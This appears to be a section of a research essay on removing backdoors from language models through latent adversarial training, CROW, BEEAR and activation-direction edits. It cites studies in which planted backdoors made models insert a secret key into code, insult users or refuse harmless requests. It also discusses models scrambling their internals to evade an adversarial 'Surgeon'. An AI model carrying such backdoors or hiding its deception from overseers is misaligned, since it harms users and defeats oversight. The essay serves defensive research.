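A targeted adversary needs examples of unwanted behaviour that are close enough to the behaviour the model is hiding. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, show how badly training can fail without them. They planted six backdoors in 4-billion-parameter models from each of two families. When triggered, two of the backdoors made the model insert a secret key into code, and the other four made it insult the user or refuse a harmless request.

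In one of the defences they tested, the defender had the advantage of knowing the trigger. This defence put the trigger into general instructions and trained the model to answer normally. The backdoors for insults and refusals then worked at most 1% of the time, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts weren't coding tasks, so the model probably had few chances to show the code behaviour and unlearn it. Adversarial training that attacks activations could easily miss a behaviour for the same reason.

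Untargeted attacks don't need such examples, but in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak tests they did about as well as targeted attacks in some cases and much worse in others.

Developers also have to choose which layers to perturb and the bound ε. With images, a person can check that a picture changed by the usual limit of 8/255 still shows the same thing, but activations offer no comparable check. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to set ε, and describe latent training as less predictable and more work to configure than input-level training. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several bounds in every experiment. They found that the dataset, the layers and the bound all mattered, and they needed extra measures to keep the training stable.

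If developers had to try 20 combinations at 12 hours each, the compute would rise from 0.05% of pretraining to about 1%, which is still feasible. Knowing which combination worked would be harder. A developer who can't test the trigger would have to borrow settings that worked on other models.

Settings and methods may not carry over well. Kim and colleagues also tested CROW, a defence that needs no trigger and trains the model to keep the direction of its activations similar from one layer to the next. Like latent adversarial training, CROW is meant to remove a backdoor through the activations, but it is a different method. On Google's Gemma model, it cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 5%, but the model lost about 15% of its measured ability and its rate of harmful answers rose by about 20 percentage points. On the Qwen model, the average attack success rate was still 63% after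 the same defence and varied widely between backdoors.

### Can small changes reach the switch?

Latent attacks take little compute only if the model has something like Jermyn's switch and a small change can flip it. Models with planted backdoors often seem to have one. *BEEAR* (2024) reports that triggers shift a model's embeddings in a fairly uniform way. Its method looks for shifts that produce unwanted answers and trains the model to answer safely despite them. Developers don't need to know the trigger, but they must supply a small set of behaviours they want to prevent.

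Kim and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations captures most of a backdoor's effect. They found the direction by comparing activations with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. They then edited the weights so that the model's layers no longer add anything along that direction. The edit cut the average attack success rate from about 99% to 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, without any further training. So once someone has found the trigger, updating the model can take almost no compute.

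The same study shows that a switch may be entangled with the rest of the model. The backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, deleting the backdoor direction raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while a more careful edit raised it by about 6. A hidden goal that developed throughout training might be even more entangled with useful abilities, or might have no single switch.

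A commenter on Jermyn's proposal described a switch that the Surgeon couldn't flip directly. Suppose one activation is very small on ordinary inputs and very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048. If the Surgeon may change each activation only slightly, it can't raise this one far enough. It would have to make small changes to many earlier activations that feed into it, and finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

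The commenter suggested capping the total change the Surgeon could make, so that it could change a few activations a lot or many activations slightly. Jermyn liked the idea. He also wanted to base the cap on the model's weights, since these limit how large an activation can become.

Both teams that built latent adversarial training used a similar budget, limiting the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a budget of 10 lets the adversary change one activation by 10 or all of them by about 0.16. The adversary still has to flip the switch within that budget. Casper and colleagues also kept altered activations between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of examples. If the switch needs a higher value than any neuron reaches on ordinary data, the adversary can't flip it directly, whatever its budget.

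### Scrambled internals

Another commenter asked why training against the Surgeon wouldn't simply teach the Agent to scramble its internals. Jermyn agreed that the training would push the Agent to become harder to attack, but he hoped it would do so by becoming robust and recognising a thought like "kill people" as something not to act on.

The commenter replied that the scrambling wouldn't have to be real encryption, only slightly too complex for the Surgeon to interpret. Training might then steer the model away from easily detected deception rather than from deception itself. Jermyn accepted that this could happen. Someone else argued that a model could scramble itself deliberately only if it knew and controlled its own activations, which would be very difficult. That makes deliberate scrambling less likely but doesn't rule out scrambling by gradient descent alone.

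Jermyn answered that developers can make the Surgeon almost as powerful as they like, and that the difficulty is keeping it weak enough for a well-behaved model to still win. In latent adversarial training, developers can strengthen the adversary by giving it more steps or a larger ε. Searching for ten times as many steps takes about ten times as much compute. A larger ε takes no more compute per step, but a large enough ε lets the adversary force bad answers out of any model, and training against it may then damage useful behaviour. If training keeps moving the switch just out of reach, developers could therefore hit the largest usable ε long before they run out of compute.

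Developers could check whether the backdoor survived by attacking the trained model with a slightly larger ε, or in layers that were not attacked during training. Every model fails at some value of ε, so they would need a similar model without the backdoor for comparison. If the suspect model starts to misbehave at a much smaller ε than the comparison model, the backdoor is probably still there. If a hidden goal arose in ordinary training, however, developers may not have a model they know is free of it.
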